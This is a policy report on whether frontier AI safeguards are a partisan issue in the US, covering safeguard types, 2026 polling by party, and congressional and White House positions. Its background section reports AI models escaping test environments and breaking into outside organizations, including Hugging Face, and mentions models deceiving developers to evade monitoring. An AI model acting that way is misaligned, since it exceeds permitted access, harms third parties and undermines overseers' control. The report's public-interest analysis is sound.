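# Frontier AI safety and party politics: is it a partisan issue, and can safeguards keep pace with rapid development?

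## What are frontier AI safeguards, and why did they become a political question in 2026?

Frontier AI safeguards are measures that companies or governments take to lower the risk of very serious harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. They range in strictness from a duty to publish a safety plan to a halt on building models above some level of capability. California enacted the first American law on the subject in September 2025. A year later, safeguards had become an issue for Congress and voters. By then, AI models had broken into outside organizations' computer systems during tests, and people who build such models had begun to say publicly that the work was moving dangerously fast.

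### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, so a law needs a fixed definition. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first frontier AI safety law in the country; the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

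Computing power is only a proxy for capability. It is useful as a legal test because developers can estimate it before training starts, but a training method that needs less of it could produce a dangerous model below the threshold. The legislature seems to have anticipated this. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, and the legislature acknowledged in the preamble that smaller companies' models may eventually need separate legislation.

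Catastrophic risk, in general use, is the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, either because people misuse a model or because they lose control of it. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An earlier version set it at more than 100 deaths, according to a California Assembly analysis. The model must also have done one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The term therefore excludes much of what worries people about AI, including lost jobs, electricity bills and children's chatbot habits, which each have their own politics.

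### What each safeguard demands of a developer

A published safety plan is the least demanding safeguard. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a document that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that danger, how it protects the model from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only in-house. It must review the plan every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new model that summarizes the risk assessments. The California Assembly's analysis of the earlier version noted that it set no particular standard for these plans. The same is broadly true of the final law, so a company with a weak plan can comply by following it. But the law does prohibit a company from quietly dropping its promises or misleading the public about whether it is keeping them.

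Incident reporting requires a developer to tell the authorities when something has gone badly wrong. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the law's four categories of incident cover harm that has already happened: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model, injury or death after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Amendments to the bill had narrowed some of the categories to events that result in harm.

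An outside auditor needs access to a developer's staff, records and sometimes its models, and then reports whether the company followed its plan. SB 53 only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors. An earlier version would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement before passing the bill. Some proposals would instead have the government approve private bodies, known as independent verification organizations, to do the checking.

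In government testing, public officials do the auditor's job, usually before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, handles this work for the federal government. President Donald Trump signed an executive order on such testing in June 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reported that the order *requests* that companies share products with the government for evaluation before a wider release, so a company can decline. A mandatory test would take more of the developer's time and require it to give up more confidentiality. Its effect would depend heavily on whether a bad result only informed the government or allowed it to act.

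Liability makes developers pay for damage after their models cause it. The expectation of having to pay is supposed to make them careful, without anyone ordering tests or blocking releases. This suits ordinary harms better than catastrophic ones, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. A firm that expects the worst case to bankrupt it has little financial reason to spend more on preventing that outcome.

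Licensing requires a developer to get a public authority's approval before releasing a model, much as a drug company needs permission to sell a new medicine. Usually, a developer can release a model first and answer for it later. Under licensing, the company must show beforehand that the model is safe enough, and it bears any losses while the authority decides. The ranking is rough here, since a lenient license could burden a developer less than a harsh liability rule.

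Pacing is a safeguard that deliberately limits how fast frontier capabilities grow, without necessarily stopping development. Developers would have to accept a shared limit on progress and let others verify that they kept to it. In July 2026, Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, which it says do not exist. The employees were particularly worried about the automation of AI research, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

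A pause is the strictest safeguard. Developers would stop work on models above some level of capability until a set date or until a specified condition is met. They could presumably keep selling and improving models below that level, so how much a pause would restrict them depends on where lawmakers set the threshold.

### How a bill becomes law

Companies can adopt some of these measures on their own, and states can impose some on firms that do business there. A single national rule needs an act of Congress, where the procedure for passing laws gives the minority party considerable power.

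A bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in identical form. A simple majority is enough in the House. In the Senate, opponents can hold up most bills by prolonging debate unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Certain budget bills are exempt, but safety rules for AI companies would be unlikely to qualify. The president can then sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house. So a party with a majority but fewer than 60 senators needs votes from the other party to pass most bills, and a party that does not hold the White House needs either the president's consent or many votes from the president's party.

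The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bills it has not passed will lapse. Sponsors of the pending frontier AI bills will have to reintroduce them and start over in committee. Democrats, who won both houses in November 2026, will then run those committees and decide which bills come to a vote. They will still face the Senate's 60-vote threshold and a Republican president's veto.

### The July 2026 incidents

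On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had left an isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking ability. They had reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. No one had told them to do this. Hugging Face had reported the break-in a week earlier without identifying its source. According to ABC News, OpenAI said the lesson was that safety "must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities".

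The news led Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, to search its own records. On July 30 it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which described three cases in which one of its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) added that the search had covered 141,006 test runs and that none of the three organizations had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic put the cases down to a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, but older models carried on after they had gathered evidence that they had reached the open internet, while the newest one stopped.

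Both companies later changed their account of what had gone wrong. OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security problem. By September, its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributed the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks, meaning strategies at odds with what people want from the models. Anthropic had called its own cases failures of operations more than of alignment, but Hall (2026) reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that the company found a fourth case and shifted its emphasis to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

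Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, does not share that emphasis. He told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practice may be a more achievable first step. Both readings can be true, since a reckless model can exploit a badly built test environment, but they support different safeguards. Better isolation, prompt reporting and outside audits should fix most of the problem if it lies in the test environments. If it lies in how the models behave, better test environments would only delay it, and the case for licensing or pacing gets stronger.

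The incidents also exposed gaps in the lighter safeguards. Break-ins that injure nobody fit poorly into California's three harm-based reporting categories, and whether they fit the fourth is debatable. A requirement to license models before release would not have covered an unreleased model. In *The people building the most powerful AI*, Brad Carson (2026), who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that Congress should require reports of incidents during internal training and testing, guarantee auditors continuing access, and set binding standards for high-risk internal tests. The July disclosures support his narrower point that the most capable models are often ones the public has never used.

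### The September 2026 warnings

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and said that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

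Researchers had quit AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time some who were staying publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

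Nobody can check a figure like 10 percent against anything, and it is not new. Nolan points to a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question specified loss of control. Hubinger also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and is not clearly on track to get one. That seems more telling than the figure, because he works in this field at Anthropic and is well placed to know.

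OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some tests after the July incidents, but OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28. Days after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Nolan reported that executives at both firms had also maintained that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. The executives acknowledged that the consequences can be worse when such a model does not follow those intentions.

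The first responses in Congress differed. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. On November 19, two House Democrats and a House Republican launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, citing the July incidents as a reason. Seven of the 26 other founding members are Republicans. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) called this notable because the White House opposes regulating AI.

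At the launch, the Republican co-chair, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, said that AI "should not be a partisan issue" and that "we don't have to choose between innovation and safety" (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus*, 2026). A politician trying to recruit colleagues from both parties would say so whether or not it were true. This report therefore examines whether the disagreement over safeguards is partisan and whether speed and safety must conflict.

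## Do Republican and Democratic voters disagree about AI risk?

Most voters in both parties want safeguards on advanced AI, so Moran's line about AI and partisanship describes them fairly well. Democrats are more worried than Republicans, by 6 to 24 points depending on the question. As recently as 2023, though, Republicans were the more worried party.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Two pollsters interviewed Americans in late September 2026, about two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, 8 percent too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Seventy-six percent of Democrats said "too fast", compared with 54 percent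 of Republicans.

The 22-point gap is far too large to be due to sampling error. The majority among Republicans is less certain. The poll's margin of error is 2.9 points for the whole sample, but if about 850 respondents were Republicans, which is a guess, the margin for that group would be between 4 and 5 points. The true figure could then be anywhere from just under half to almost 60 percent.

AP-NORC also asked what the government's priorities should be. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control, workers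 and innovation, but differed on environmental harm and competition with other countries.

Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27 for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ninety-one percent said it was very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Eighty-six percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it.

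Majorities that large leave little room for a party split. If Republicans made up 30 percent of the sample, at least 70 percent of them must have called guardrails important, even if every Democrat and independent did too. By the same calculation, at least 53 percent of Republicans must have favored the safety standards. The real figures are almost certainly higher, since some of the people who disagreed will have been Democrats and independents.

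Quinnipiac offered respondents four options on the pace of AI development. More wanted companies to slow down (47 percent) than to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety (30 percent). *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which covers a CBS News poll from the same month, reports in its headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

### Where the party gap is wide and where it is narrow

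Max Roser, founder of Our World in Data, compared five surveys from 2026 to see whether Americans' negative views of AI depended on how pollsters asked. In all five, which randomly sampled between 1,320 and 3,488 people, more respondents were negative than positive (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). In the largest, which the Pew Research Center ran in June, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Fifty-six percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned, while about one in ten in each party were more excited.

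Other polls compared the parties on narrower questions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), large majorities of voters in each party put protecting the public interest first among the aims of AI regulation. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports 68 percent support for a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release, based on a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation.

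| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026, from Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Worried about losing work to AI (employed people) | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 50% | 32% | 18 |
| Government should review top models before release | AI Policy Institute, from Star-Telegram | 76% | 64% | 12 |
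| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, June 2026, from Roser | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Protecting the public interest comes first | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |

The widest gap comes from a question about how serious the risks are. YouGov's figures count only people who chose "very serious", so the 29 percent excludes Republicans who consider the risks real but moderate. The gaps are much smaller on the two questions about what the government should do, which cover review before release and protecting the public. Republican voters seem less frightened of AI than Democrats but nearly as willing to have rules for it. These views are compatible, since people can want a new drug tested without being afraid of it.

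The 12-point gap calls for caution because polls of this kind include only small groups from each party. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports another of the institute's surveys, which included 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans in a sample of 1,007 likely voters. The margin of error was 4.2 points for the whole sample, which implies about 7 points for each party and 10 for the difference between them. If the review question had a similar sample, the 12-point gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

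### From agreement about effects to agreement about rules

In an older survey of politicians, by contrast, Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI but disagreed about what to do. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and again in spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release, with just over 500 in each round. Large majorities of the officials foresaw more surveillance and misinformation, and most expected AI to be good for American innovation. In 2022, however, 75 percent of the Democrats and 43 percent of the Republicans thought the government should regulate AI. Officials who expect harm may still doubt that the government can prevent it, and Republicans have long been more likely to doubt this.

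A year later the figures were 84 percent and 68 percent. The gap had narrowed from 32 points to 16 because Republicans moved much further. They moved before AI companies' own staff were publicly warning about the technology, and before any model had broken out of a test environment. The release of ChatGPT is the obvious candidate for the cause, though Hatz and colleagues could not rule out others.

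The later figures come from ordinary voters and use different wording, so they cannot strictly show whether the gap has kept closing. Still, the 12-point gap on review before release and the 6-point gap on protecting the public suggest that the parties' voters are no further apart on policy than those officials were in 2023, and perhaps closer.

Worry has followed a different course, which Pew has tracked for years with nearly the same question. Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in June 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in 2025. By June 2026, on Roser's figures, it was 56 percent among Democrats and 49 percent among Republicans. Republicans were thus the more worried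 party by 13 points in 2023, the parties were about even in 2025, and Democrats were the more worried by 7 points in 2026.

In 2026, Republican and Democratic voters differ more over how alarming AI is than over whether it needs rules, unlike the officials, who agreed on AI's effects but split over regulation.

Democrats are keener than Republicans on regulating AI but have less faith in the government that would do it. In March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats were again the more doubtful party in February 2026, when Pew Research Center next examined the subject (*In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). This is hardly surprising with a Republican in the White House, but it might make some Democrats warier of a licensing scheme run by this administration than of standards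 set by an independent body.

### How much the wording does

Few people oppose "guardrails," a word that suggests safety without any burden, so Quinnipiac's 91 percent is among the weaker pieces of evidence here. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, an advocacy poll from the AI Policy Institute, offered an even starker choice: 81 percent of voters in competitive Senate states preferred guardrails and 6 percent preferred no regulation. That result shows little about whether those voters would want an audit, a license or a short list of reporting duties.

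Support for AI safeguards is higher when a poll names the specific measure and who would carry it out. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that, in a July survey of 1,690 adults, 89 percent backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, 89 percent backed compulsory disclosure of safety-test results, and 80 percent backed federal power to block a risky system. The AI Policy Institute found 68 percent support for a seemingly similar review process, but its question had the *government* create it. Differences in samples and answer options may account for some of the 21-point gap, but low trust in both government and AI companies makes it plausible that the word "independent" adds a good deal of support by itself.

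Questions about extinction have a similar weakness. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is a fair reading, but questions worded with both "could" and "potentially" are easy to agree with. Another September poll, reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), found a figure 10 points lower. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own, the loss of control feared in much of the September warnings.

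Poll results also depend on whether people are offered a middle option. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent did. Even the share who think AI is moving too fast varies between polls. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of the voters in a mid-September poll thought so, while AP-NORC put the share at 64 percent of adults less than two weeks after that report.

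Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed, from 55 percent in March to 53 percent in September. If these opinions were weakly held, the summer's break-ins and the resignation in September ought to have shifted them sharply. Opposition to a new data center nearby did rise over the same months, from 65 to 72 percent. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) also reported that more people were worried about AI's speed than before, based on Pew's mid-October survey of 5,273 adults. People seem to have a more settled view of whether AI is good for them than of how fast it should go.

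### An experiment with trade-offs

A conjoint experiment avoids some of the problems with question wording. Researchers show people two hypothetical policies side by side, each with randomly chosen features, and ask which they prefer. They then estimate how much each feature raised or lowered a policy's chance of being chosen, so nobody has to say outright whether safety matters more than innovation. Because features are combined at random, a preference for one feature cannot be a side effect of a preference for another.

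Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people, including 2,012 in the United States. The others were in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain. Respondents read a balanced account of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and then compared policies for each area. Each policy aimed at either safety or innovation, put either the government or technology firms in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level.

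Aiming at safety rather than innovation raised a policy's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, from about 44 to about 56 percent. The other two features each made a difference of about 3 points, in favor of government and of international rules. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and was not statistically significant in China.

Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports Quinnipiac's finding that 81 percent of Americans put safety before innovation, which may make twelve points look small. Part of the difference comes from how the twelve points were calculated. If the researchers drew the features independently, the two policies had the same aim in half of the pairs, so the aim could not affect the choice there. In the other half, the safety policy must have won about 62 percent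 of the time to produce the overall result, which is still well short of 81 percent. Many people who tell pollsters that safety comes first will sometimes pick an innovation policy when it has other features they like. The seven-country average probably also understates the American preference.

Left-right ideology made no difference to which policies people chose or to their general support for regulation. Their views depended on how risky and unpredictable they thought AI was, and how much they expected it to affect them personally. This is the best evidence that opinion on AI does not simply follow from a person's other political views. But the analysis of ideology pools all seven countries, and ideology is not the same as party, so it could miss a split between American parties.

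Fox News's May poll shows how that could happen. Voters overall split 51 to 49 percent on whether the United States should coordinate AI rules with other countries, but six in ten Democrats wanted coordination and six in ten Republicans wanted the country to act alone. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and an even partisan split would produce the same overall result.

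The experiment also provides little evidence about voters' views on frontier models as such. Its policies covered uses of AI that are easy to picture, such as policing, and none involved a trade-off.

### What happens when safety has a cost

Quinnipiac's question on safety standards did include a tradeoff, "even if it slows down AI development". Support was 86 percent, only 5 points lower than for guardrails. But most Americans already think AI is moving too fast and would see slower development as a benefit, so the question tests their commitment less than it seems to. A better question would include a tradeoff they would dislike, such as lower economic growth, delays to new medicines or the loss of a lead over China.

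The Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polls don't show how support for a safeguard changes once voters hear that it might cause the country to lose its AI lead over China. In the Quinnipiac survey, 69 percent agreed that staying ahead of China in AI was important. Claims Journal noted that it was unclear how respondents ranked this against safety, because they weren't asked to choose. AP-NORC's respondents rated human control well above competition with China, but they rated each goal separately, so they could call both very important.

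This matters for the party question because competition with other countries is one of the two priorities on which AP-NORC found that Republicans and Democrats differ. It is also President Trump's main stated reason for not slowing down. An opponent of safeguards would persuade Republican voters more effectively by talking about China than by denying that AI is dangerous, because those voters probably already care about competition with other countries. Polls that never mention China would not show the effect of this argument in advance.

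### Could party leaders change voters' minds?

Few voters have studied pre-release testing or audit rules. On subjects like these, people often rely on elite cues, which are signals from party leaders about what position to take. A voter with only a weak opinion hears that a trusted leader opposes a bill and concludes that the bill is bad, while supporters of the other party draw the opposite conclusion from the same news. Voters in the two parties can therefore come to disagree without learning anything new about the bill itself. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that on polarized issues, people tend to follow their party's politicians and give less weight to substantive arguments.

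The polls show some signs of this. Republicans became less worried about AI between 2023 and 2025, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Trump, who has championed the industry. The Washington Times (2026), citing the Axios Harris survey of corporate reputations, reported that the two parties viewed AI companies similarly in 2024, but that by 2026 Democrats had almost no favorable view of them left and Republicans had warmed to them.

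The timing is suggestive but not conclusive. Democratic worry rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president, so a reaction against Trump cannot explain that part of the increase. Republicans have also not followed Trump very far. He has opposed slowing AI down, but a majority of them told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast.

A poll could measure the effect by describing one bill to everyone, telling a random half that Trump supports it, and comparing the answers by party. Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group, came close to this in a December 2025 poll about a bill to stop states from regulating AI. It told Democratic respondents that Trump and some Republicans in Congress were the bill's main proponents, and 71 percent of those respondents said Democratic leaders should oppose it. The poll had no comparison group that heard no names, so we can't tell how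 many were reacting to the bill and how many to Trump.

Such cues could work because neither party has a clear reputation for handling AI better. When AP-NORC asked which party would do so, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent said neither could do a good job. An earlier Fox News (2026) poll of 1,001 registered voters, reported in April, favored the Democrats by 51 to 46 percent, a lead within the margin of error. Supporters of either party may therefore not yet feel that loyalty requires a particular answer.

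### Whether voters would act on it

Voters can tell a pollster they approve of safety testing without caring enough to change their vote over it. A member of Congress who votes against testing has more to fear from a few voters who would switch sides over it than from a large majority who approve of it but vote on other issues. The polls above measure approval much better than they measure willingness to switch.

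Claims Journal described AI as a key issue in the midterm campaign because of data centers and fear of job losses. These concerns are more immediate than catastrophic risk, and they let candidates campaign against AI without taking a position on frontier models. For example, a candidate could appeal to voters angry about their electricity bills by promising to block a data center, and may then take office without having committed to anything on testing, audits or licensing.

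## Where do the leaders of the two parties stand?

Politicians disagree about frontier AI more sharply than voters do. President Trump opposes "robust" regulation of any kind, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison for those who break it. Between those extremes, Republicans and Democrats sponsor bills together, and neither party has settled on a position.

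The table sorts some of the main figures by what they asked for between September and early December 2026, from the lightest demand to the heaviest.

| What they want for frontier AI | Republicans | Democrats and allies |
|---|---|---|
| No binding federal rules that could slow development | Donald Trump, David Sacks | |
| Talks with AI companies before any vote | Mike Johnson | |
| Narrow duties to test for and report catastrophic risks | John Thune | Amy Klobuchar |
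| A federal evaluation program, or a compulsory "kill switch" | Josh Hawley, Nathaniel Moran | Richard Blumenthal, Ted Lieu |
| Slower development | Mike Rogers | Hakeem Jeffries |
| A pause on the most advanced models | | Elissa Slotkin |
| A pause, plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar |

The top of the table is all Republican and the bottom all Democratic, but the middle three rows are mixed. A single scale also leaves out politicians' disagreements over who should be in charge (the companies, the president or Congress) and whether to believe AI companies that warn about their own products.

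### How far Trump moved

Trump appeared to harden his position on AI guardrails within a day. On September 13, the day after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*). In another post he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments.

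By the end of September, Trump had signed an accord with AI company leaders that provides for internal and external reviews (Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). In November, days after the midterms, he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working on them with Democrats, as long as regulation did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). On November 19, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed to be managed carefully, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026).

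This is less of a shift than it seems, because in November Trump more or less returned to his position of September 13, before the "hoax" post, when he accepted guardrails in principle. He now concedes that AI has dangers to manage, but he still objects to rules that would slow American companies and has not said which safeguards he would sign into law. A request that companies submit models for testing would fit what he said in November, but a licensing law almost certainly would not.

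Trump is willing to use government power over AI companies. Boak reports Trump's boast that the administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) report in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* that he also insists he alone should have authority to regulate AI. An act of Congress would take away some of that discretion, because it would impose the same duties on every company and still apply under the next president. So part of the dispute is about who decides, and a Republican senator could disagree with Trump about that without fearing AI more than he does.

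### The other Republicans

House Speaker Mike Johnson has been cautious about acting on AI but has not ruled it out. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium, wanted a summit with Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the major AI companies, and said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution". The next day he told reporters that "we may need to do something", though he also pointed to existing guardrails and corporate responsibility. Johnson, who says he has never used an AI chatbot, argued that Congress lacks expertise because it is not inside the frontier companies. This lack of expertise is a reason to be careful about writing detailed rules, but also a fairly good argument for putting government evaluators inside those companies.

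David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to be Trump's AI czar and still advises him, is more hostile. He says that if OpenAI and Anthropic think progress is too fast, they can slow down without making Washington restrain their competitors. Johnson has repeated this argument. Sacks has also attributed the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

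John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has broken with Trump more quietly. He told reporters that AI carried "some potential consequential risks", that guardrails on frontier models made sense to him, and that "Congress has a job to do". He wants a "light touch" and thinks some people always dwell on the worst case. But he and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have a bill that would require frontier companies to guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. Kight and colleagues report that he was working with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, to reintroduce it. Thune's dissent is among the mildest from Republicans, but it is probably the most important because he controls the Senate's schedule until January.

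Josh Hawley of Missouri goes further. In September, he and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal program that would assess and monitor AI systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter first reported in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who co-chairs the new House caucus, and the California Democrat Ted Lieu have a bill that would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems.

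The most surprising name in the table is Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan. Rogers said that Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that the government could catch up, which is nearly what the Democratic leader in the House was asking for. But he was running in a swing state with the election seven weeks away, and his social media statement did not commit him to any particular bill.

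It is hard to tell how many other Republicans agree. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) cites an MS NOW report that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers said they take the risks of AI seriously. That is a small share of the about 270 Republicans in Congress, though the reporters presumably did not ask all of them. Lawmakers who take the risks seriously may also still vote against bills to address them.

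### Democrats agree on urgency, not on a remedy

Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, responded to the September warnings with a call to "slow down the pace of development". Former President Barack Obama urged the party to make AI a priority but did not ask for a slowdown. At a private fundraiser on September 10, he asked Jeffries to set up a framework for public debate on AI's risks and regulation, and said AI could benefit society if managed well. This account comes from *"안전" vs "중국 경쟁"⋯AI 속도 놓고 엇갈린 오바마·트럼프* (정, 2026), a Korean article that draws on The New York Times. Obama's view is in some ways closer to Thune's than to Jeffries's, since he and Thune both want safeguards and neither has asked for a slowdown.

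Other Democrats have begun by proposing select committees on AI. Ruben Gallego of Arizona wants a bipartisan one in the Senate with the power to subpoena witnesses and documents, and Lieu has privately proposed one for the House. Select committees are good at investigating, but they usually cannot send a bill to the floor, so the existing committees would still have to agree on a bill.

Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a stronger body. In a Substack post, Slotkin (2026) described a bipartisan Joint Committee on AI, drawn from both houses, with "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight". Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. That committee could not pass laws either, but it could send the same bill to both houses, which joint committees normally cannot do, and it had largely exclusive jurisdiction over nuclear matters. A similar committee on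 AI would make it harder for one chair to block a bill, so the current chairs might resist it.

In an interview on December 6, Slotkin proposed the committee and also called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models, new data centers and sales of powerful chips to China, citing national security (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Her plan also includes an "AI Bill of Rights" (McNamara, 2026, *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects*). Slotkin is a moderate from a state that Trump won in 2024, so the demand for a pause no longer comes only from the party's left. Her tone was less bipartisan than her proposed committee, saying, "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing."

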